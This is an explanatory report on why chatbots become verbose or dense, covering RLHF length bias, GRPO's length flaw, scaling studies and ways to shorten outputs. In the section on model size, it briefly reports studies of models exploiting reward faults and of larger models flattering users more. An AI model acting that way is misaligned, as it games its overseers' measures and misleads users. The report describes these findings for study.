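In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would pick. The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If people pick the longer answer slightly more than half the time, the reward model can learn to reward length itself.

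*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Meta's Llama-7B with three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack contains votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains machine-generated preferences about conversations.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
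| Correlation between length and reward, same question | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before → after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the original model after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The reward model learned a strong preference for longer answers from data that favored them only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would match the WebGPT preferences only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that the few pairs on which they became confident were mostly ones where the longer answer had been preferred.

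To separate length from quality, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, training raised the average reward by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, about 2% of the total gain. The 2% figure is shaky because training lengthened the answers so much that few bands contained answers from both before and after. When they kept the model closer to its starting point, the share was 15%, which is still small.

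They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

LLM judges liked the models trained on length about as much as the ones from ordinary RLHF, but they may have been responding to more than length. On WebGPT, the model trained on length averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as after ordinary RLHF, and still beat the original model 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the training made answers more descriptive as well as longer, because it also penalised the model for straying far from its original way of writing, which rules out repetitive filler.

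The best evidence that the preference data caused the longer answers comes from the Stack dataset. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers did not win more often, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF model's answers 57% of the time. The same balancing barely changed the RLCD reward model, whose correlation with length fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

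Reward models have changed since then. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) had five of them choose between right and wrong solutions to school maths problems. The right solutions averaged 171 words, and 477 when padded. DeBERTa, an older reward model, picked the right solution 49.5% of the time when it was short, no better than guessing, and 83.7% of the time when it was padded. For a newer model from Ai2, padding lowered the rate from 81.2% to 56.2%. Several of the newer models penalised padding, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length when curating the training data.

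*PIKA* (2025) reports a milder bias toward longer answers. A reward model chose the longest of five candidate answers for 30.8% of 5,000 prompts, whereas a model indifferent to length would choose it about 20% of the time. Some of the difference may be because longer answers were better, and *PIKA* reasonably concludes that length is not the dominant factor. People don't always prefer longer answers, and *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on real votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted reply.

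So RLHF can certainly lengthen answers, and in 2023 it did so for poor reasons. How much it explains the wordiness of a chatbot from late 2026 is hard to know, because that depends on a private reward model that might now lean either way. (LLM judges, which developers sometimes use in place of reward models, also differ in this respect, as Soumik found.)

### Rewards for right answers

Reasoning models also train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The program scores only the answer, not the style, so it can't introduce a preference for long responses, but responses often get longer anyway. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that during one model's training, the average response grew to more than 20,000 tokens on competition mathematics and coding, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 68% to 80%. The usual interpretation is that the model is learning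 to explore alternatives and check its work.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that part of the growth can come from a flaw in the training formula. They studied GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero. For each question, the model generates a group of G responses, and each one earns a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO compares each response with its group:

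A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

A_i is called the advantage of response i. It is positive for right responses and negative for wrong ones. Leaving out a rule that limits the size of each update, training then tries to increase

(1/G) × Σ_i (1/|o_i|) × Σ_t ρ_i,t × A_i

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρ_i,t is the current probability of token t in that response divided by its probability when the model generated it. Because of the factor 1/|o_i|, training pushes each token's probability up or down with weight A_i / |o_i|.

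Suppose half the responses in a group are right, so that each wrong one has an advantage of −1. Each token in a 100-token wrong answer gets a push of −0.01, while each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets −0.001. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, and the model's wrong answers gradually get longer. Among right answers, training favours short ones, because their tokens get a stronger push upwards.

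The correction, which Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions:

(1/G) × Σ_i Σ_t ρ_i,t × (R_i − mean(R))

Every token in a wrong answer now gets the same penalty, however long the answer is. Separately, dropping the standard deviation stops questions the model nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, from having too much influence on training.

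Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with the corrected version. At first, responses got longer and rewards rose under both. When rewards began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, while the corrected version limited their length. On test problems, the model trained with the corrected version was about as accurate, and its wrong answers were much shorter. So although some of the growth was useful, GRPO's formula alone caused part of it.

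The same flaw appeared in five popular open-source programs for PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. They also divided by response length, although PPO's published formula does not. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the practice over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports their account with a different comparison, in which training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, still recommends the correction to developers whose models write more and more without becoming more accurate.

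Some of the self-checking in reasoning traces predates this training. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero, already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero did this more often, but Liu and colleagues found that more self-checking did not necessarily make it more accurate.

Training on checkable answers doesn't always lengthen responses. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response from Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B got shorter during training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose responses grew when the training data included a large set of mathematics problems and shrank sharply without it. The paper's explanation is that a model moves towards whichever response length more often gives correct answers on its training problems.

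In *Mechanisms of Matter* (2025), a materials science test, two models trained to reason wrote longer outputs than the Qwen2.5 models they came from. When this kind of training adds length, most of it probably goes into the reasoning, since that is where a model works out the answer. The training therefore explains over-reasoning better than it explains a wordy final answer to a simple question.

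### A default style of explaining

Gemini 3 Flash's reply to "42", which mentioned an atomic number and a baseball shirt, looks more like a habit than an attempt to solve anything. One explanation is that post-training teaches a model a thorough, explanatory style, which it uses whether or not it suits the question. A person who asks how vaccines work probably wants several paragraphs. If most training prompts are like that, the model may learn to write several paragraphs about everything.

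Reward models may encourage parts of this style directly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists features that these models can favour regardless of how helpful the answer is, including bold text and exclamation marks. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores also depend on how closely the text resembles a particular language model's style. This bias was harder to correct than length bias.

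This explanation fits hedging less well. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of right answers, five reward models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. Training with such a reward model should make a chatbot hedge less.

Chatbots add some caveats that don't express uncertainty, such as a note that impurities can shift the freezing point of water. Rewarding detail could encourage these. Other caveats may appear because the model is unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang made the same argument about verbose replies.

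The evidence for a default style is mostly descriptive and weaker than the evidence for the other two causes. A good test would be to train copies of one model on the same number of examples, varying only the share that call for a one-line answer, and then ask each copy trivial questions.

### Would any of this grow with size?

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim conjectures that larger models learn a reward for length more thoroughly because they have more capacity to act on it. Some of Hakim's figures fit this. On the inverse-scaling problems, large models' outputs averaged 202 tokens and small models' averaged 127, despite similar numbers of reasoning steps. The gap may be smaller on ordinary problems, given how Hakim chose these.

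A better test would give models of several sizes the same training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, did this with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained all three on people's preferences between summaries, using direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model. They then checked how well length alone predicted what the training had done:

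log(probability of a response after training / probability before) = γ × length + error

If this equation fits well, training changed the probability of a response mostly according to its length. The equation fitted the 1-billion-parameter model much better than the two larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity relies on simple features such as length, while a more capable one can learn subtler signs of quality.

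This is the opposite of what Hakim's conjecture predicts, and it comes from a much cleaner comparison. But the largest of these models would count as small in Hakim's study, so the trend might change at 70 billion parameters. The fit measures only how well length predicts the change, not which model ended up writing the longest summaries.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews studies of whether larger models exploit other faults in rewards more, and the results are mixed. In one study, more capable systems often earned higher scores while doing worse at the real task. Another compared two model sizes and found little difference. Most of the studies cover only two to five sizes. Several found that larger models flatter or agree with users more, so it is possible for an unwanted habit to grow with size.

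*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) gives Hakim's idea some indirect support in the case of training on checkable answers. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models learned more from the same amount of data and computing power. If larger models also learn more about length from the same training, the same faulty reward would affect them more. But the finding is about solving mathematics problems, and a model that learns the task faster may need less padding.

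In *GeometryZero* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to geometry problems grew longer, shrank and grew again during GRPO training, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses did not grow again after shrinking. The paper attributes the difference to the smaller model's limited capacity. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model's responses did grow again when the researchers trained it with their own algorithm instead.

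*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which a penalty for length shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's output far more than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The paper's explanation is that the training problems were so easy for the larger model that it could cut 90% of its reasoning and still be right. The result might instead mean that larger models respond more strongly to any incentive about length, but the paper's explanation is simpler.

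The simpler explanation is more convincing because it fits Wu and colleagues' evidence that larger models need fewer steps. Training models of every size on similar examples could therefore make the larger ones over-reason more, even if all sizes learn a reward equally well.

The flaw in GRPO, by contrast, gives little reason to expect larger models to be more verbose, because it lengthens wrong answers and larger models usually give fewer of them.

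### Pressure towards denser text

Training can also push a model to use too few words. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that training on checkable answers rewards a model for packing information tightly, because the grading program checks only the result, not whether a person could follow the text.

The study covers conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and from five smaller open ones. It counts features that earlier experiments link to slower or harder reading. These include nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), long stacks of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), clauses that leave out an optional "that", and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail").

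All nine recent models used more of these inanimate subjects, and more rare word combinations, than human writers did. In conversation, most of them also stacked more nouns and put more distance between words that belong together. Those conversation gaps may be exaggerated, because the human text was film and television subtitles, which are unusually simple. Clark and colleagues also translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording. Most of the difficult features became rarer, so the models could have expressed much the same content more plainly.

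Post-training seems a much more likely explanation than model size. Clark and colleagues tested three versions of Ai2's Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, and the differences from the translated text grew from the base version to the chat version to the reasoning version.

To test whether pressure to be brief can produce such text, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn structured data into English sentences, with a penalty for length. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter correct form, such as one with "that" and one without. People use both, and tend to keep "that" when the next words are hard to predict. With even a small penalty, and nothing to keep the model close to its original style, it used the short form more than 98% of the time in the two "that" constructions it was trained on. It also began dropping "that" from constructions that were not in its training. The shortening spread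 less reliably to unrelated grammar, appearing in only one of four other constructions.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can make prose denser, but it used a small model and an artificial task. It doesn't show that this happened in Claude or GPT, whose training is private. Clark and colleagues also counted features of the text rather than timing readers, so they don't know how much harder any particular reply is to read.

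A reply can be both too long and too dense if it has unnecessary sentences and each one is hard to follow. Cutting words can make the sentences even harder to follow. In an invented example, "user session timeout warning banner" is five words, and "a banner that warns users before their session times out" is ten. The shorter one does better under a word limit, but most people would find the longer one easier to read.

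Newer models don't necessarily write denser prose. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the difference was clearly larger than the margins of error.

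## What makes models briefer without lowering their scores?

A user can ask for less text in the prompt, choose a lower setting, or pick a model trained to write less. Software can also intervene during reasoning. Several figures below come from *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training method and tests it against competing methods.

| Remedy | Model | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy | Source |
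|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for concise reasoning | Qwen3-14B | 12–17% of the reasoning | −0.9 to +2.0 points | Carlon and colleagues |
| Lower the effort from extra high to medium | GPT-5.5 | 65% | −4 points | Du and colleagues |
| Turn reasoning off | GPT-5.5 | 98% | −64 points | Du and colleagues |
| Penalise rechecking during training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57% | +6.4 points | Chang and colleagues |
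| Train the model to decide whether to reason | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22% | +3.7 points | Chang and colleagues |
| Stop at the first complete answer (an estimate) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 40% of the trace | changes about 4% of answers | Chang and colleagues |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't rank the remedies. The two gains from training also depend on a tight token limit.

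### Working out what the length is costing

The right remedy depends on why a model loses marks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's accuracy per token into the share of responses it finishes, the share of finished responses that are right, and the average length.

Suppose two models both score 40% with responses averaging 4,000 tokens. The first finishes only half its responses but gets 80% of those right, while the second finishes all of them and gets 40% right. Shorter traces or a higher token limit could help the first model a great deal, but shorter traces would probably only make the second reach its wrong answers sooner. If a third model finishes and scores well but uses twice as many tokens as it needs, shortening its responses would save money without raising its score under an answer key.

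Kaiser and colleagues compared 14 open models on four reasoning tests. The models' efficiency rankings changed less from test to test than their accuracy rankings, so a model that is inefficient on one test will probably be inefficient on another.

### What to ask for

Setting an explicit maximum length works fairly well, since most of the models in *LIFEBench* stayed under one. "Be concise" is less dependable. Zhang, Das and Zhang, cited by Borisov and colleagues, found that GPT-4 used more words than necessary about half the time on some tasks, even when told to be concise. A prompt that improves one release's responses may also make the next release's worse. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes that model as more concise by default than GPT-5.5 and warns that "Be concise" can make its responses too brief.

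OpenAI suggests telling the model what a short answer must keep and what to cut first, such as introductions, repetition and generic reassurance. This amounts to putting the grading criterion in the prompt. If the grader has a list of key facts, the prompt can specify the kinds of fact required. If a program compares the answer with a key, the prompt can specify where to put the answer and in what form. *MDIA* comes closest to testing this approach, with an instruction to cut filler but keep drug doses and warning signs. Its developers also tuned other things, so the instruction may not fully explain the shorter answers.

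OpenAI also recommends giving examples of the desired length and letting the model output a request for more words if the limit is too tight. The second idea is useful when a missing fact would be worse than a request for another 50 words.

Asking for short reasoning is different from forbidding it. On Hakim's selected problems, large models scored higher with brief reasoning than with none. The effect of "Reply with the answer only" depends on the model. A reasoning model can still work through the problem in its trace before giving a one-word answer, but a model without a trace has nowhere else to reason, so the instruction prevents it from doing so.

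Prompts can also discourage models from reasoning at length before they answer. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message, but warns that this doesn't reliably reduce thinking on Claude Haiku 5.5, for which it recommends lowering the effort setting.

### What the settings do

The main developers now mostly offer levels of reasoning rather than token budgets. These are the options for some current models, from the documentation of OpenAI (*Using GPT-6*), Anthropic and Google:

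| Model | Levels | Default | Can users turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low to max | medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none to max | medium | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low to max | high | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low to max | medium | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low to max | medium | Yes, except at the top two levels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low to high | medium | No |

Google's older Gemini 2.5 models take a budget in tokens, up to 24,576 for the Flash version, but Google warns that a model may go over or under it.

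These levels mostly control the reasoning trace. GPT-5 models have a separate verbosity setting for the answer itself, with three levels. OpenAI says it influences the amount of detail but doesn't impose a hard limit. The lowest level can lower scores under a rubric that rewards coverage, such as HealthBench's. GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed replies full of lists and tables, so OpenAI advises developers to describe the style they want in the prompt.

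Independent measurements show sharply diminishing returns from reasoning effort. When Artificial Analysis (2025) tested GPT-5, its Intelligence Index score was 44 at minimal effort, 64 at low, 67 at medium and 68 at high, while token use varied 23-fold. The blog post *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* uses the firm's index to compare the settings of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Effort | Index | Estimated cost per task |
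|---|---|---|
| low | 51 | $0.18 |
| medium | 56 | $0.29 |
| high | 57 | $0.43 |
| extra high | 59 | $0.63 |
| max | 61 | $0.95 |

Going from low to medium adds five points for 11 cents. The next five points cost 66 cents. (The scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 aren't comparable with each other, because the firm changes the tests in its index.)

Higher effort still scores best at the top of the current ranking. Artificial Analysis puts Claude Fable 5.2 at max and extra high in the first two places, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra at max and Fable 5.2 at high. A Fable user who drops from max to high therefore still gets a higher score than nearly every other model. Anthropic similarly says in its documentation that most of Fable 5.2's gain is already present at high and that max often adds only a little.

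On some tasks, more reasoning effort lowers the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) had models judge how well sets of software tests covered what they were meant to check. GPT-5 nano's average error was 9.7 points at low effort and 17.0 at high effort, which also cost six times as much. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model's error rose less, from 14.0 to 15.8. GPT-5 nano is presumably much smaller, so this result doesn't suggest that extra reasoning harms larger models more.

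*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that extra-high effort still raised scores on AIME mathematics problems but barely raised them on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on recall. On a coding test, GPT-5.2 scored half a point lower at extra-high effort than at medium, a drop small enough to be chance. In *GTAGym* (2026), a test built on video-game tasks, three models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot didn't consistently do better at max effort than at high, though those runs were not a controlled comparison.

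Output length also understates the cost of running a model as an agent. An agent processes its accumulated history as it goes, so a longer run uses more input tokens as well (*What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, 2026).

### How anchor-based process rewards work

Developers can also train the excess out. An ordinary length penalty subtracts a little reward for every token, whether the model spent it solving the problem or checking the answer for the fifth time. Chang and colleagues designed anchor-based process rewards (APR) to penalise only the checking. They call the point where the final answer first appears the reasoning anchor, and everything in the trace after it the answer-stable tail. Training works as follows:

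1. The model attempts each mathematics problem eight times, with at most 8,192 tokens per attempt.
2. A program splits each trace into sentences and finds the first one that contains the model's own final answer. To rule out coincidences, such as the same number in the question, that sentence must contain concluding words or the next one must start checking the result.
3. The program counts the tokens from the end of that sentence to the end of the trace. This is the length of the tail, L.
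4. A right answer earns 1 − βL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer earns 0.
5. A training algorithm called DAPO makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. It uses only problems that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

Suppose two attempts both reach the right answer in 2,200 tokens. The first spends 2,000 tokens solving the problem and 200 checking, while the second spends 500 solving and 1,700 checking. An ordinary length penalty penalizes both equally, but with β at 0.0002, the value used for the smaller of two models, APR gives the first 0.96 and the second 0.66.

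The program looks for the model's own answer rather than the correct one because models also recheck their mistakes. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the tail took up 39.8% of the trace when the answer was right and 42.5% when it was wrong. Wrong answers still receive no length penalty, because a penalty could make a finished wrong answer earn less than an unfinished one, and the model might then learn to keep writing until it hit the limit.

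Step 5 avoids a problem with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, one of the two divisions that Dr. GRPO removes. When all eight attempts are right, their rewards differ only in the length penalty. The division then cancels the penalty's weight, β, so a mild penalty affects training as much as a severe one.

Too severe a penalty can lower accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty strength β was 0.0005, so a right answer with a tail of more than 2,000 tokens gets a negative reward, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues chose values of β that kept the reward positive for an average tail of about 1,400 tokens. In a comparison on the smaller model, the weaker penalty gave 4% better accuracy and only slightly longer responses.

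### What APR gained, and why

Chang and colleagues tested two distilled models on five sets of mathematics problems. Averaging those results gives:

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Original | 44.7% | 5,195 |
| | APR | 52.0% | 2,449 |
| | DLER | 54.9% | 2,508 |
| 7 billion | Original | 55.2% | 4,931 |
| | APR | 61.6% | 2,137 |
| | DLER | 64.6% | 2,196 |

The paper's headline accuracy gains of 16.3% and 11.5% are relative. In percentage points, they are 7.3 and 6.4.

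DLER is an earlier method that sets a fixed length limit during training and doesn't look for an anchor. It beat APR on all five tests at both sizes while using only 2–3% more tokens. APR did remove more of the rechecking, leaving a tail of 14.2% of the trace in the smaller model, compared with 23.0% for DLER. But DLER got better marks, so locating the waste precisely doesn't seem to be necessary for a good result. (The two methods may also have used different amounts of training.)

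Much of APR's gain in accuracy probably comes from finishing in time. The researchers allowed 8,192 tokens in the tests too, and the original 1.5-billion-parameter model often ran out. They searched its unfinished traces for the correct answer, which makes it possible to estimate how many marks the limit cost:

| Test | Traces unfinished | Unfinished traces containing the right answer | Points lost this way | APR's gain |
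|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73% | 11% | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| AMC | 42% | 41% | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| MATH-500 | 7% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.4 |

On the two competition tests, APR's gain is close to the number of points the original model had lost to the length limit. On MATH-500, where the original model nearly always finished, halving the length did not raise the score. With a higher limit, the original model might catch up. On Olympiad Bench, APR gained 8.9 points even though the researchers found no unfinished traces that contained a matching answer, so finishing sooner after the answer can't be the full explanation. The model may also have learned to reach answers faster, or improved from practising on 33,000 more mathematics problems.

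In the unfinished traces that contained the right answer, an average of 61% of the text came after it.

### Stopping early and routing

A stopping rule is meant to get the same saving without retraining. Chang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash find the first complete answer in each of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 traces. That answer matched the final one 95.8% of the time, and the rate varied little with problem difficulty. Stopping there would have changed about one answer in 24, some for the better and some for the worse.

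A rule that stops the model while it is still generating text is harder to build, because the software has to detect a complete answer before the model has had a chance to revise it. Caldarella and colleagues tried a simple version in 2026, and it slightly lowered accuracy.

The 95.8% figure need not conflict with their finding that Qwen3 lost a right answer on 22% of GPQA questions. Some of their forced answers came before the model had reached a conclusion, whereas Chang and colleagues counted only answers that the model had written unprompted. The models and tests also differ, but many of the lost answers may have been guesses that a sensible stopping rule would have rejected. If so, early stopping mainly saves tokens and would raise accuracy little unless a limit is close.

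Routing sends easy questions to a cheaper model or to a mode that thinks less. A separate router can misjudge a question, and it adds another component to maintain. Some developers instead train the model itself to choose. AdaptThink (2025) teaches a model to skip its reasoning when a question looks easy. When Chang and colleagues tested it in 2026, it cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's tokens by 37% and raised its average accuracy by 2 points. But the model's score fell from 85.1% to 80.8% on MATH-500 and from 30.3% to 24.7% on Minerva, a set of university-level problems. The 7-billion-parameter version lost only 1.1 points on Minerva and gained 1.5 on MATH-500, perhaps because a stronger model is better at telling which questions are easy.

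Some commercial models already adjust how much they reason to suit the request. According to Anthropic, Claude evaluates each request and may skip thinking for a simple factual question, even at a high effort setting.

### Where shortening costs marks

Accuracy falls most on hard problems when the model can't reason at all, as GPT-5.5's 64-point drop shows. Training can also shorten the reasoning too much. ShorterBetter, which uses the length of the shortest correct attempt as its target, cut the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on Minerva by 79%, to 901 tokens, and accuracy fell from 36.2% to 31.6%. With APR, the same model used 1,647 tokens on those problems, and its accuracy rose to 38.4%. ShorterBetter also lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 4 points. It raised accuracy on the harder AIME problems by almost 8 points, probably because the original model so often reached the length limit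 on them.

Brevity is also risky when the answer depends on several parts of a text. Suppose a contract gives a 30-day notice period on page 3 and an exception for the first year on page 40. A model that stops at the first relevant passage misses the exception and gives a short, confident and wrong answer. The evidence on such questions is less direct. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, at low effort with long agent prompts. In Zhou and colleagues' study of summaries, reasoning helped most with long, complicated conversations.

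Summaries can become more concise by leaving out information the reader needs. This happened when Yuan and Zhang had GPT-4.1 pick out key sentences before writing its summaries. A grader who measured only length or conciseness would have counted the change as an improvement.

### Choosing settings for two tasks

A grader might check a summary of a long council meeting against a 50-word limit and four key facts. A suitable prompt would be: "Summarise this meeting in at most 50 words of plain prose. Include the decision, its cost, the start date and the main objection. Leave out background and who spoke." The limit leaves enough room, as this invented 25-word reply shows: "The council voted 7–4 to close Mill Lane to cars from 3 March. The scheme will cost £240,000. Shopkeepers objected that they would lose deliveries." Fifteen facts wouldn't all fit, so the prompt would need to rank them.

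Medium effort is a reasonable start for summarising a meeting, since the facts may be scattered across it. For a short news article, low effort is probably enough. Higher effort is unlikely to help, since longer thinking has had mixed results in summarisation. If the model has a verbosity setting, it should be low.

The token limit should stay high even when the summary is short, because reasoning counts toward it. One of OpenAI's examples asks GPT-5 for about 80 words with a cap of 120 tokens, but the reasoning alone could use all 120. A program should count the words in the summary, because models often misjudge the length of what they write. If the summary is too long, the user can send it back with the word count and a reminder of which facts must stay.

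For a hard mathematics problem with an answer key, the prompt should specify the form of the answer without limiting the reasoning: "Give the final answer as a whole number on the last line, with nothing after it." High reasoning effort is a sensible start, and extra high is worth using if it has raised scores on similar problems. On Du and colleagues' problems, moving from high to extra high raised GPT-5.5's score by only 1.5 points and used about a third more tokens.

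The token limit should be generous because individual responses can run much longer than a model's average. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, and Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels. If the model reaches the limit before finishing, the user should raise it and try again. Lowering the effort would also help the model finish, but a problem this hard probably needed the reasoning.
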